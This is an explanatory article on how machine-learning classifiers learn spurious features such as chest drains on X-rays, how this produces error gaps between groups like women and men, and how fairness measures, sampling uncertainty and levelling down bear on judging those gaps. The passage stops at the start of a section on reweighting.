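# Spurious correlations and group-level failure in deployed machine-learning classifiers

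## Spurious features and the groups a classifier fails

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. It might mark a chest X-ray as showing a collapsed lung or not, or an online comment as abusive or harmless. Developers do not write the rules for this by hand. They gather training data, which are past cases that each carry a label (the right answer, or what somebody recorded as the right answer), and an algorithm adjusts the classifier until its answers fit the labels. Ordinary training judges the fit by the average over all examples. For n examples with inputs x and labels y, the algorithm looks for the classifier f with the smallest value of

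(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

where the loss is a number that grows as the answer gets further from the label. The literature calls this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.

A low average error can hide a subset of cases in which the classifier is nearly always wrong. The cause is often a spurious feature, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in the setting of use. A core feature, by contrast, is linked to the label in every setting of interest. Researchers have studied reliance on spurious features under several names, including shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) explains that the problem easily escapes notice because test data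 often contain the same spurious link as the training data, so accuracy stays high until the classifier is used on cases from elsewhere.

### The chest-drain example

In a pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung partly or fully collapses. One treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain shows up on an X-ray, and hospitals take many X-rays after treatment has begun, so their archives contain many pneumothorax images that show a drain.

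Suppose an archive holds 1,000 films, each from a different patient, in these proportions:

| | Drain on the film | No drain on the film |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 450 | 50 |
| No pneumothorax | 50 | 450 |

A classifier that answers "pneumothorax" if and only if it finds a drain is right on 900 films out of 1,000. Its accuracy is 100% for sick patients with a drain and well patients without one, but 0% for sick patients without a drain and well patients with one. Weighting each cell's error by its share of the data gives an average error of 0.45 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.10. A classifier that examined the lung itself and erred on 12% of the films in every cell would have an average error of 0.12, so ordinary training would rank it below the classifier that uses the drain. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*,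 that how easily an algorithm can learn each feature also matters.

Each of the four cells is a group, a subset of cases for which errors are counted separately. Groups can also be defined by a personal attribute such as sex, or by a combination of attribute, feature and label. The two cells of 50 are minority groups because the usual link between drain and disease does not hold in them. A minority group in this sense need not be a social minority. One of the two contains patients who have the disease but no drain. These are the patients a doctor would most want to find, since those with a drain on the film have already been diagnosed.

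In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network trained on a public set of 112,120 chest films. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain, although 80% of pneumothoraces in the test set had one. The team then measured AUROC, roughly the chance that the network gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random well one. It was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUROC of 0.87 did not reveal this difference.

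These numbers alone do not prove that the network used the drain, because doctors may leave a small collapse to heal without one, and a small collapse is harder to see. Films of patients without pneumothorax are a cleaner test, since a drain should make no difference there. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), Olesen, Weng and colleagues found that their own network was more confident of pneumothorax when a drain was present, both in patients who had the condition and in those who did not. Newer models that learn from images paired with text show similar signs. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), all but one of the tested models detected pneumothorax better on films with drains. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026), one such model, MedCLIP, was more confident of pneumothorax in patients without the condition if they had a drain.

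### How a drain becomes a gap between women and men

Suppose the 500 sick patients are 250 women and 250 men, and 40 of the 50 without a drain are women. A classifier that relies only on the drain misses 40 of the 250 sick women (16%) and 10 of the 250 sick men (4%). This is a group gap (a difference in a stated error measure between two groups) of 12 percentage points, even though the classifier doesn't use sex and women make up half of the sick patients. In any group, this classifier's miss rate is the share of sick patients who have no drain, and its false-alarm rate is the share of well patients who have one. Any group difference in who gets a drain, or in when the hospital takes the film, therefore directly affects the error rates.

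Something close to this seems to have happened in two widely used datasets. Olesen's team investigated a question left open by *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023). Pneumothorax classifiers did better on men in the NIH dataset, even when trained only on women, but better on women in the CheXpert dataset. A fixed difference between male and female bodies is unlikely to explain a gap that changes direction, but differences in how often patients had chest drains might. Among NIH patients with pneumothorax, 49.5% of men and 42.8% of women had a drain, so a classifier that relied only on drains would miss a larger share of women. In CheXpert, men and women with pneumothorax had drains about equally often, but among patients without pneumothorax, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had one, so the same classifier would raise false alarms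 more often for men.

Olesen and colleagues then compared AUROC for men and women on CheXpert test films. The sexes differed significantly when drains occurred at their natural rates (p < 0.001), but not when the test set had equal drain rates for both sexes (p > 0.1). The second result does not show that the difference was zero, especially as CheXpert had drain labels for only 972 cases, and Olesen and colleagues mention other illnesses among the patients as a possible further cause. It is also unclear how common such gaps are. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models covering 13 findings and found a significant sex difference in AUROC in only one dataset.

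### When the personal attribute is itself the spurious feature

A gap between groups of people can also arise more directly, when the spurious feature is itself a group trait such as sex. If "man" replaces "drain" in the same table, there are 450 sick men, 50 sick women, 50 well men and 450 well women. A classifier that uses only sex is again 90% accurate, but it misses every sick woman and raises a false alarm about every well man.

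A classifier can use a patient's sex even when sex is not one of its inputs. Research before *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) had shown that neural networks can infer self-reported race, sex and age from medical images far better than radiologists can, which raised the concern that disease models use these attributes as shortcuts. A common example outside medicine is CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which 95% of the images of blond people show women, so blond men are the minority group. Models trained on CelebA to recognise hair colour tend to infer gender and use it to make their predictions.

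A network may be able to infer sex without using it to reach a diagnosis. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues point out in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) that a model's internal representation may correlate with sex merely because features of the disease do.

Both routes can lead a classifier to miss more sick women than sick men. Telling them apart requires group labels, which record the group each case belongs to, and those labels must cover the relevant attribute. A hospital that has recorded patients' sex but not whether they had drains can measure the gap in the drain example but can't identify its cause. Hiding patients' sex from that classifier would not help either, because the classifier did not use it.

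### What counts as spurious

Researchers do not agree on what makes a feature spurious. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed how the word is used in 287 papers. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, due to chance or to a third variable behind both. Only 12 of the papers (4%) relied on that meaning. The largest share, 44%, objected to correlations that fail to carry over to new data. Others objected that a feature was irrelevant to the task (36%), that it could do harm (28%), or that a human would not use it (18%). Many papers gave more than one reason. The last three reasons are judgements about what a classifier may properly base its answer on. The definitions therefore fall into three broad groups, based on cause, stability and legitimacy.

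The causal definition counts a drain as spurious, as it should, because a drain does not cause pneumothorax. But it also counts the edge of the collapsed lung as spurious, because both are effects of the disease, and the lung edge is exactly what a radiologist looks for. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) treats problems in which the label causes the features separately from those in which the features cause the label. It requires a prediction to stay the same when a chosen factor changes and everything else stays fixed. This works well for the drain, but an analyst first has to choose the factor, which the paper calls "a problem-specific judgement".

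*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) treats a feature as spurious if its link to the label changes from one setting to another. In the standard example, most photographs of cows have a green background, but the strength of that link varies between collections, while the shape of a cow does not. The drain is also spurious by this test, since few patients have one when they first arrive at an emergency department. The definition's weakness is that someone must choose which settings count. Bell and Wang observe that no correlation survives every conceivable change of data, so requiring stability everywhere would make every feature spurious.

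A classifier can rely on a stable correlation that is still illegitimate to use. For example, abusive comments consistently mention minority groups more often than harmless ones do, but a filter that relies on this pattern will wrongly flag people who innocently describe themselves as gay.

It is harder to decide whether sex is a spurious feature for pneumothorax, because sex does affect the risk. Zhong, Goldacre and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in incidence of pneumothorax in England*, analysed 72,275 hospital admissions for spontaneous pneumothorax (the kind not caused by injury) and found an incidence 2.29 times as high in men as in women. A classifier could give a man's X-ray a slightly higher score than a woman's X-ray that otherwise looks the same.

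On the causal definition, this seems at least partly acceptable. *Management of Pneumothorax in Emergency Medicine Departments* attributes the excess of cases among men to a longer chest, which raises the pressure at the top of the lung, and to more smoking. Chest length is a fairly direct physical link between sex and the disease. Smoking habits differ between societies, and they add no risk for a man who has never smoked. Petersen and colleagues sketch several causal paths from birth sex to a medical image and ask which ones a disease model should ignore. They knew of no work in medical imaging that had separated the paths.

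Under the stability definition, whether sex is a spurious feature depends on where the classifier is used. Men have more pneumothoraces than women in all of these data, but the ratio varies. Among the English admissions, there were 4.0 men for every woman at ages 15 to 34 and 1.8 from age 65 on, partly because more women live that long. *Trends in recurrence of primary spontaneous pneumothorax in young population*, a Korean study of patients under 35 that excluded those with certain other lung diseases, found 6.0 men for every woman. A classifier that learned from young patients how much to adjust for sex would adjust too much on a geriatric ward.

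Whether a classifier can legitimately use a patient's sex depends largely on what the doctor wants from the output. Zhong, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in pneumothorax mortality in England (2004–2023)*, give a yearly incidence of 17 to 24 per 100,000 men and 1 to 6 per 100,000 women. If the output is an estimate of risk, ignoring this difference discards information. The added error can be large where a disease is common. Petersen and colleagues cite a proof that, if a classifier must return positive answers at the same rate in two groups, their error rates add up to at least the difference in prevalence. With prevalences of 12% and 4%, the two error rates must total at least 8 percentage points, however good the model is. But if the output is meant to report what the film shows, a doctor who already takes the patient's sex into account would be counting it twice if the classifier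 used it too.

So sex is not spurious here in the way the drain is. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes a similar distinction for text, between features that are irrelevant to the label and features the label partly depends on. In a new setting, a classifier can ignore the first kind without losing useful information about the label, but not the second.

Stability in a named setting of use is the most practical of the three definitions, because people can check it against data from that setting. It does not cover links that are stable but unfair, like the one in the comment filter. It seems clearer to call the features in such links illegitimate than to stretch the word "spurious" to include them. An automated search for correlations cannot identify which features are spurious either. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows with a toy model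 of language that nearly every input feature will correlate with the label, so someone who knows the subject has to decide which correlations are a threat.

### Other causes of a group gap

A performance gap between groups can have causes other than a spurious feature. The training data may contain too few examples of a group. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip-fracture model that detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 91.1% of a type that made up 13% of the cases. The labels may also be wrong more often for one group, so the classifier learns the mistakes, which are then counted as correct in a test that uses the same labels. Some groups have harder cases, for instance when breast or fat tissue obscures part of the image. However, when Weng and colleagues cropped the breasts out of chest X-rays, the gap between the sexes remained.

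Groups can also differ in their base rate, meaning how common the condition is, and a classifier may then give one group higher scores than another. If the same decision threshold applies to everyone, the group with higher scores gets more false alarms and fewer misses, even if the classifier ranks patients equally well within each group. Higher scores can have other causes, and this pattern is common. In one of the two hospitals where Lotfinia and colleagues could compare patients by race, 107 of the 117 models had significantly different false-alarm rates between groups, with a median difference of 12 per 100 films without the finding, while none differed significantly in AUROC.

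## Measures of error across groups

The racial comparison of chest X-ray models showed that the same classifier can have a large gap between groups on one measure and none on another. Someone therefore has to decide which errors matter in a given use. The choice depends mostly on what happens to a person after each kind of error.

### The confusion matrix and what it measures

Most measures start from a confusion matrix, which counts a classifier's answers by whether they were right. For a yes-or-no classifier, the four counts are true positives (TP, people it flags who have the condition), false negatives (FN, people it clears who have the condition), false positives (FP, people it flags who don't have the condition) and true negatives (TN, people it clears who don't have the condition).

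Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 people. Half of group A and a fifth of group B have the condition. In both groups, the classifier flags 80% of the people who have it and 10% of those who do not.

| | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | TP, FN, FP, TN | 400, 100, 50, 450 | 160, 40, 80, 720 |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / n | 50% | 20% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / n | 85% | 88% |
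| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (TP + FN) | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / n | 45% | 24% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN / (TN + FN) | 81.8% | 94.7% |

The false negative rate matters most where a miss does serious harm. In disease screening, it is the share of sick people whom the test misses and who go untreated. The false positive rate matters where a flag does harm, for example by leading to a needless biopsy or a fraud investigation. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines two criteria based on these rates. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in every group. In the paper's lending example, people who would repay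 a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. Equalized odds also requires the same false positive rate in every group. The classifier in the table satisfies both criteria.

Demographic parity requires that groups be selected at equal rates, whether for a job, a loan or an inspection, regardless of whether the decisions are correct. The classifier in the table fails this criterion. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in another, as long as the percentages match. The criterion also rules out a perfect classifier here, which would select 50% of group A and 20% of group B. However, labels can be unfair. If past managers promoted fewer women than deserved it, a classifier can have equal error rates against those records and still repeat the managers' judgement. Demographic parity does not rely on those records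 because it compares only selection rates.

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, here 24/45 or 0.53. Under US guidelines on employee selection from 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) is a sign of adverse impact. A perfect classifier would have a ratio of 0.40, further below that threshold than the imperfect classifier in the table. In December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Before the vote, the National Law Review gave January 2027 as the projected effective date and quoted the commission as saying that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

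Predictive values matter to anyone who acts on the classifier's output. A flag is wrong one time in nine in group A and one time in three in group B, so a doctor who treats all flags alike will overtreat group B. Negative results are less reliable in group A, where 18% of the people the classifier clears have the condition, compared with 5% in group B. Equal PPV across groups is called predictive parity.

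Many classifiers produce a score instead of a yes or no. A score is calibrated within a group if, among people in that group who receive a score of 0.3, about 30% have the condition, and likewise for other scores. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a slightly weaker definition, under which a given score must correspond to the same risk in every group, even if that risk differs from the score. If it does not, a decision-maker who applies one cut-off to everybody is too strict with some groups and too lenient with others. Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity, because the people above a cut-off may have mostly very high scores in one group and mostly borderline scores in another.

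Per-group AUROC is the chance, within one group, that a random person with the condition outscores a random person without it (ties count as half). A low value means no cut-off will separate the group's cases well. But AUROC does not reflect the cut-off in use. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, trained a network on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays, and tested how often it correctly classified films as normal or abnormal. At a shared cut-off, specificity (1 − FPR) for the label "no finding" differed significantly between racial groups, while AUROC did not. The groups had similar ROC curves but were at different points on them, which suggests checking the cut-off before retraining the network. Sutariya and Petersen also warn against comparing groups on F1 or the area under the precision-recall curve, both of which change with the base rate, or on the usual calibration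 error, which changes with sample size.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest value of (TP + TN) / n among the groups. It does not measure how much better the other groups fare. It also depends heavily on how the evaluator defines the groups. In the table, it is 85% if the groups are A and B, but 80% if people with and without the condition count separately.

All of these measures simplify the harm. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, point out that the standard measures assume a positive decision is equally good or bad for everyone who receives it. But a drug with severe side effects, for example, helps patients who have the disease and hurts those who do not. Wilms and Heitz would assign a separate benefit to each combination of decision and true label, then compare the groups' average benefits. This reflects the harm more accurately, but someone has to choose a value for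 each benefit.

### Which measures a spurious feature moves

Two classifiers from the pneumothorax example produce very different patterns of error. One relies only on the chest drain, and misses 40 of 250 sick women and 10 of 250 sick men. Suppose it also raises false alarms for 25 of 250 well women and 25 of 250 well men. The other relies only on sex, in an archive with 450 sick men, 50 sick women, 50 well men and 450 well women.

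| | Drain only: women | Drain only: men | Sex only: women | Sex only: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87% | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| True positive rate | 84% | 96% | 0% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Selection rate | 47% | 53% | 0% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value | 89.4% | 90.6% | no flags | 90% |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The drain classifier's true positive rate differs by 12 points between groups, but its positive predictive values differ by only about one point, and its impact ratio of 0.89 passes the four-fifths benchmark. The sex classifier is equally accurate for women and men even though it misses every sick woman. If it gave each man a score of 0.9 and each woman 0.1, it would also be perfectly calibrated within both groups. Its AUROC would be 0.90 over all patients together but 0.50 within each sex, and only the separate values would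 show that it cannot distinguish sick patients from healthy patients of the same sex.

The most dependable comparison between groups is therefore of error rates among people with the same true label. Hardt and colleagues make a related point about equalized odds, which allows a prediction to depend on group membership only through the true label and so forbids using the group as a proxy for that label. A spurious feature does not always change both the false positive and false negative rates. The drain classifier has no gap in false positive rates between women and men, because equal shares of well women and well men have drains.

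Worst-group accuracy can directly reveal the classifier's reliance on the drain, but only if the group labels include the drain. It is 87% for groups defined by sex, 84% for groups defined by sex and disease, and 0% for groups defined by drain and disease.

A gap in error rates between groups doesn't show that a classifier relies on a spurious correlation, since the gap can have other causes. Hardt and colleagues showed that two situations with different causal structures, and perhaps different verdicts about fairness, can produce exactly the same joint statistics of label, prediction and group, so no measure based on those statistics alone can distinguish them.

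### Why the measures conflict

The classifier in the first table has equal error rates and unequal predictive values, and this follows from the base rates. Write p for a group's base rate and n for its size. The group has p × TPR × n true positives and (1 − p) × FPR × n false positives. Since PPV is the share of true positives among all flags,

(1 − PPV) / PPV = FP / TP = [(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × TPR]

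and therefore

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.10 for group A and 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10 for group B. If the two groups had the same PPV and TPR, only the first factor would differ, so their false positive rates would have to differ.

Chouldechova used this equation to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, based on its error rates. Its developer replied that a high-risk score was about equally likely to be right for Black and white defendants. The data covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. In a shorter version of the paper, Chouldechova (2016) gives false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23%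 for white defendants, and false negative rates of 28% and 48%. These figures imply predictive values of about 62% and 59%, so both ProPublica's and the developer's descriptions were correct.

The equation requires some imbalance in error rates but does not determine its size. With equal PPV and equal TPR, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was nearly 2, largely because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black defendants who reoffended than of white defendants who did. Chouldechova notes that even if the overall rates were balanced, differences could remain among defendants with similar criminal records.

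The result shows only that PPV, TPR and FPR cannot all be equal across groups when base rates differ and PPV lies strictly between 0 and 1. The conflict does not arise for a perfect classifier, or for one that misses some cases but produces no false positives, although the second classifier's negative predictive values would differ between groups. Any two of the three measures can be equal. Chouldechova also cites a parallel proof by Kleinberg and colleagues, which covers calibrated scores and the average scores of people with the same outcome.

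The equation also does not prevent all the measures from improving together. Suppose a better classifier reaches a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% in both groups. The predictive values rise to 94.7% in group A and 81.8% in group B, and the gap between them shrinks from 22 points to 13. Fewer sick people go undetected and fewer well people get a false alarm. The impossibility result is therefore not a good reason to avoid looking for such improvements.

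### Gaps that remain in a good model

A disaggregated evaluation, which reports results separately for each group, can precisely measure a real gap even when the model has no flaw. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict as well as their inputs allow, which sets aside the effects of scarce data and poor training. Even these models generally perform differently across groups, because the groups' cases differ.

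Suppose the best possible classifier is right 95% of the time on clear X-rays and only 50% of the time on ambiguous ones. If 20% of group A's X-rays and 40% of group B's are ambiguous, the best attainable accuracy is 86% in group A and 77% in group B. This nine-point gap involves no spurious feature. Better images might close it, but a different way of training on the same images would not.

Which error measures are equal across groups depends on how the groups differ. Under covariate shift, the groups have different mixes of inputs, but the same input implies the same risk in every group. The best model is equally well calibrated for all of them, but its error rates generally differ. Under label shift, the disease looks the same in every group and only its prevalence varies. A model that does not receive the group as an input has equal error rates in this case, but the same score can correspond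 to different risks in different groups. Chest X-rays probably fit neither description exactly, because images of women and men differ in more than how often they show disease.

Pfohl and colleagues propose supplementing the raw comparison with a controlled one. The evaluator chooses a variable that might explain the gap and reweights the whole test population until that variable is distributed as it is in the group of interest. The statistic is

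T = (group's average performance) − (reweighted population's average performance)

and a value near zero means that the chosen variable accounts for the difference. In the example, reweighting all films so that 40% are ambiguous gives an accuracy of 77%, the same as in group B, so T is zero. Pfohl and colleagues also tried the method on US census data. The model's inputs explained differences between racial and ethnic groups better when the task was to predict income than when it was to predict enrolment in public health insurance. For insurance, knowing a person's race or ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group.

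A gap that can be explained may still be unacceptable. Pfohl and colleagues caution that their test can't always separate a difference inherent in the data from one caused by a badly fitted model. For example, matching sick women and men on drains would reduce the drain classifier's 12-point gap to zero and correctly identify drains as the source, but the classifier would still have missed 40 sick women because of a shortcut. Also, if patients' selection into the dataset depended on both their illness and their group, neither the raw nor the controlled comparison is valid without further assumptions about that selection.

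### Small groups

Minority groups are often small, and their measured error rates are correspondingly uncertain. For an accuracy a measured on n cases, the usual approximate 95% interval is

a ± 1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) / n)

For a group of 50 cases and an accuracy of 80%, the normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of ±11 percentage points. The interval for the difference in accuracy between two such groups is ±16 points. Estimates of error rates are even less precise, because each uses only part of the group. If 20% of the 50 people have the condition, the true positive rate is calculated from ten people, and at a rate of 80% the normal approximation gives ±25 points.

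Picking out the worst of many groups adds a further distortion. If ten groups of 50 cases all have a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest observed accuracy will average about 71%, and the gap between the lowest and the highest will average about 17 points. With 500 cases per group, the lowest would still average about 77%.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this problem affects every summary of group differences that they found in research papers and software, including the difference between the best and worst group. All of them overstate the disparity on average. For the variance across groups, the excess has a simple form:

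expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups' estimates

An analyst can estimate the sampling variance and subtract it. Analysts commonly get an interval for the result with the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random redraws of the data. But the redraws add noise, so Lum and colleagues subtract a second term. On the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for predicting income, the uncorrected summaries indicated statistically significant disparities and the corrected one did not.

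Sutariya and Petersen's more recent software uses Wilson intervals for accuracy and error rates, which are more reliable than the simple formula when groups are small or rates are near 0% or 100%. For a group with 50 correct answers out of 50, the simple formula gives 100% ± 0, while the Wilson interval runs from about 93% to 100%. The software also corrects for the number of tests, since an analyst who checks 20 groups at the 5% level should expect about one false discovery even if no group differs. To limit the number of tests, it compares each combined group with people who differ on every defining attribute, for example women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. Such a comparison cannot show whether sex or age is responsible for any difference.

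Users can also set a minimum group size. This avoids reporting noisy estimates, but it excludes the smallest groups from the analysis, and Lum and colleagues warn that people in these groups may already be marginalised. In the Adult dataset, some combinations of race and sex contain fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one.

Alternatively, an evaluator can pool data from several years or sites, provided the classifier and the patients have not changed much. An evaluator can also partially pool the groups by moving each estimate towards the overall average, with the estimates for small groups moving furthest. If true accuracies vary between groups with a standard deviation of 5 points around an average of 80%, a group of 50 with an observed accuracy of 70% would get an estimate of about 76%. Partial pooling reduces error on average, but it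 also makes the classifier look more accurate than it is for a small group it serves badly. The evaluator should therefore report the raw figure and its interval alongside the pooled estimate.

How much the uncertainty matters in an audit depends on where the burden of proof lies. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) defines a group's disparity as its average performance minus a target, and certifies a model if the confidence intervals for the disparities include zero. An interval that includes zero means only that the audit failed to find a difference. A small sample therefore helps the model pass, because it widens the interval. For example, a group of 50 with 70% accuracy against a target of 80% would probably pass.

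Requiring positive evidence that each group's error rate is acceptable reverses the burden of proof and can require a very large sample. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) considers a group that makes up 1% of cases and has a failure rate of 15%, three times the permitted level, while everyone else has a rate of 2%. An audit of 400 randomly chosen cases would include only about four from the group and would pass the system with 85% probability. Enlarging the audit to 1,600 cases makes a pass virtually certain, because the overall failure rate is low. Certifying an acceptable group of that size with 80% probability would take a random sample of 31,200 cases, which would include about 312 from the group. An auditor with group labels could sample those 312 directly, which is a strong practical reason to record the labels.

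### Levelling down

The accuracy gap between two groups can narrow because the classifier gets worse for the better-served group. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found this in experiments on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. They compared published methods for making classifiers fairer to women and men, averaging the results over 13 facial attributes. Every existing method they tested lowered accuracy for both the better-served and the worse-served sex, and the gap narrowed because the better-served sex lost more.

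Their explanation is that large networks fit their training images almost perfectly, so error rates on those images are close to zero for every group and a fairness penalty has nothing to correct. The gap appears on new images, and the methods did not use held-out images to estimate it. The methods could still reduce the gap by making the network less accurate overall, since a classifier that answers at random has equal error rates in all groups.

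Zietlow and colleagues' own method added artificial images generated from real ones. In a test with 10,000 training images, it raised worst-group accuracy from 85.7% to 85.9% but widened the gap in true positive rates from 23.2 to 25.0 points. Someone choosing the classifier with the smaller gap would have picked the one with the lower worst-group accuracy. When the groups were combinations of sex and the attribute's label, and the training set had 160,000 images, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%, so that case did involve a trade-off.

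Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell later found a milder pattern in two widely used software toolkits (*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, 2023). Russell worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. The researchers made small changes to the toolkits' introductory examples, one of which used reweighting, and ran them on income and credit datasets. The methods raised the chosen rate for the disadvantaged sex and lowered it for the advantaged one. Reporting only the gap would not show this.

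They argue that such losses are often indefensible, and use cancer screening to show why. Suppose a system detects 70% of future lung cancers in Black patients and 85% in white patients. Flagging more borderline Black patients raises their rate to 78% but causes more false alarms, and the hospital judges that any further increase would cause too many. It could still close the gap by flagging fewer white patients until their rate is also 78%. Out of every 100 white patients who will develop cancer, seven more would then go without a warning, and no Black patient would benefit. Software tends to produce this solution because it is designed to find the most accurate classifier that satisfies the equality requirement, and changing the answers for borderline cases in both groups reduces accuracy the least.

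One reply is that a loss to one group sometimes makes another group's gain possible. If a hospital has a fixed number of scans, giving more of them to Black patients leaves fewer for white patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this and object only to losses that help no one. To tell these two kinds of loss apart, an evaluator needs to know each group's rates before and after the change, and whether a shared resource or limit connects the groups.

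Another reply is that equality has value in itself. A pluralist egalitarian, who counts equality as one good among several, can say that levelling down improves a situation in one respect but makes it worse overall. This defends equality as a value without defending what happened to the white patients in the example. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down can rarely be justified in the decisions people currently use machine learning for. They accept measuring gaps as a warning sign but are concerned about choosing a model because its gap is small.

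The alternatives reward improvement instead of equality. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its worst-group accuracy, and Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates that every group must reach. Wilms and Heitz describe prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for disadvantaged groups. These measures can also mislead. A classifier that flags everyone has a perfect worst-group true positive rate. If a cancer affects fewer than one person in a hundred, a model that clears everyone is over 99% accurate. If the worst-served group has the most ambiguous cases, its accuracy may be close to the attainable limit, and worst-group accuracy will then not reveal avoidable errors in the other groups.

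## Theory of why classifiers rely on spurious features and when reweighting stops it

In the chest-drain example, a classifier that relied only on the drain was more accurate on average than one that relied on the lung. A small mathematical model shows that this can happen even with unlimited data and flawless training. It also shows what reweighting (making some training examples count more than others) can achieve and, with a few additions, why reweighting can lose its effect in large neural networks.

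### A model with two features

The model used here is a simplified version of one from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature x is a noisy measurement of the label, normally distributed with mean y and variance 1. The spurious feature a is also +1 or −1, and it equals y in 95% of cases, regardless of the noise in x. The 5% of cases in which a and y differ form the minority groups. In the X-ray example, y would be the disease, x the visible evidence in the lung and a the drain.

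To be right as often as possible, a classifier should choose the more probable label given x and a. Comparing the two normal densities at x gives log odds of [(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / 2 = 2x. The spurious feature contributes odds of 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1, in favour of whichever label it matches. With natural logarithms, the total is

log [P(y = +1 | x, a) / P(y = −1 | x, a)] = 2x + a × log 19

The best rule answers +1 when this sum is positive, which means when

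x > −a × ½ log 19 ≈ −1.47 × a

The spurious feature therefore shifts the threshold on x up or down by 1.47. In a patient with the disease and no drain (y = +1, a = −1), the classifier detects the disease only if x exceeds 1.47, but x averages 1 in such patients. The chance of a correct answer is Φ(1 − 1.47), or 31.8%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The chance rises to Φ(1 + 1.47), or 99.3%, for a patient with both the disease and a drain. The average accuracy is 0.95 × 99.3% + 0.05 × 31.8% = 96.0%.

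A rule that ignores a and predicts +1 whenever x is positive is right with probability Φ(1), or 84.1%, in every group. Ignoring the spurious feature lowers average accuracy by 12 points. More data of the same kind would not help the minority groups, because it would only bring the learned rule closer to the one with the shifted threshold. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and test loss for regression with many input features. Some reliance can therefore improve predictions on data that resemble the training data.

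The advantage depends on how often *a* matches the label where the classifier is used. If that rate falls from 95% to about 77%, the two rules are equally accurate on average, and below that the rule that ignores *a* is more accurate.

The minority error in this model is Φ(1.47 − 1), where 1.47 measures the pull of the spurious feature and 1 the pull of the core feature. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derive a formula of the same form for a network's internal representation:

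worst-group error = Φ(½ × spurious term − ½ × core term)

The spurious term grows with the distance between groups that share a label but differ in the spurious feature, and with how closely the classifier's weights align with that difference. The core term depends in the same way on groups that differ in label. The formula suggests that training could reduce the spurious term directly, and Park and colleagues do this by adding a penalty to the loss.

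### What reweighting does in this model

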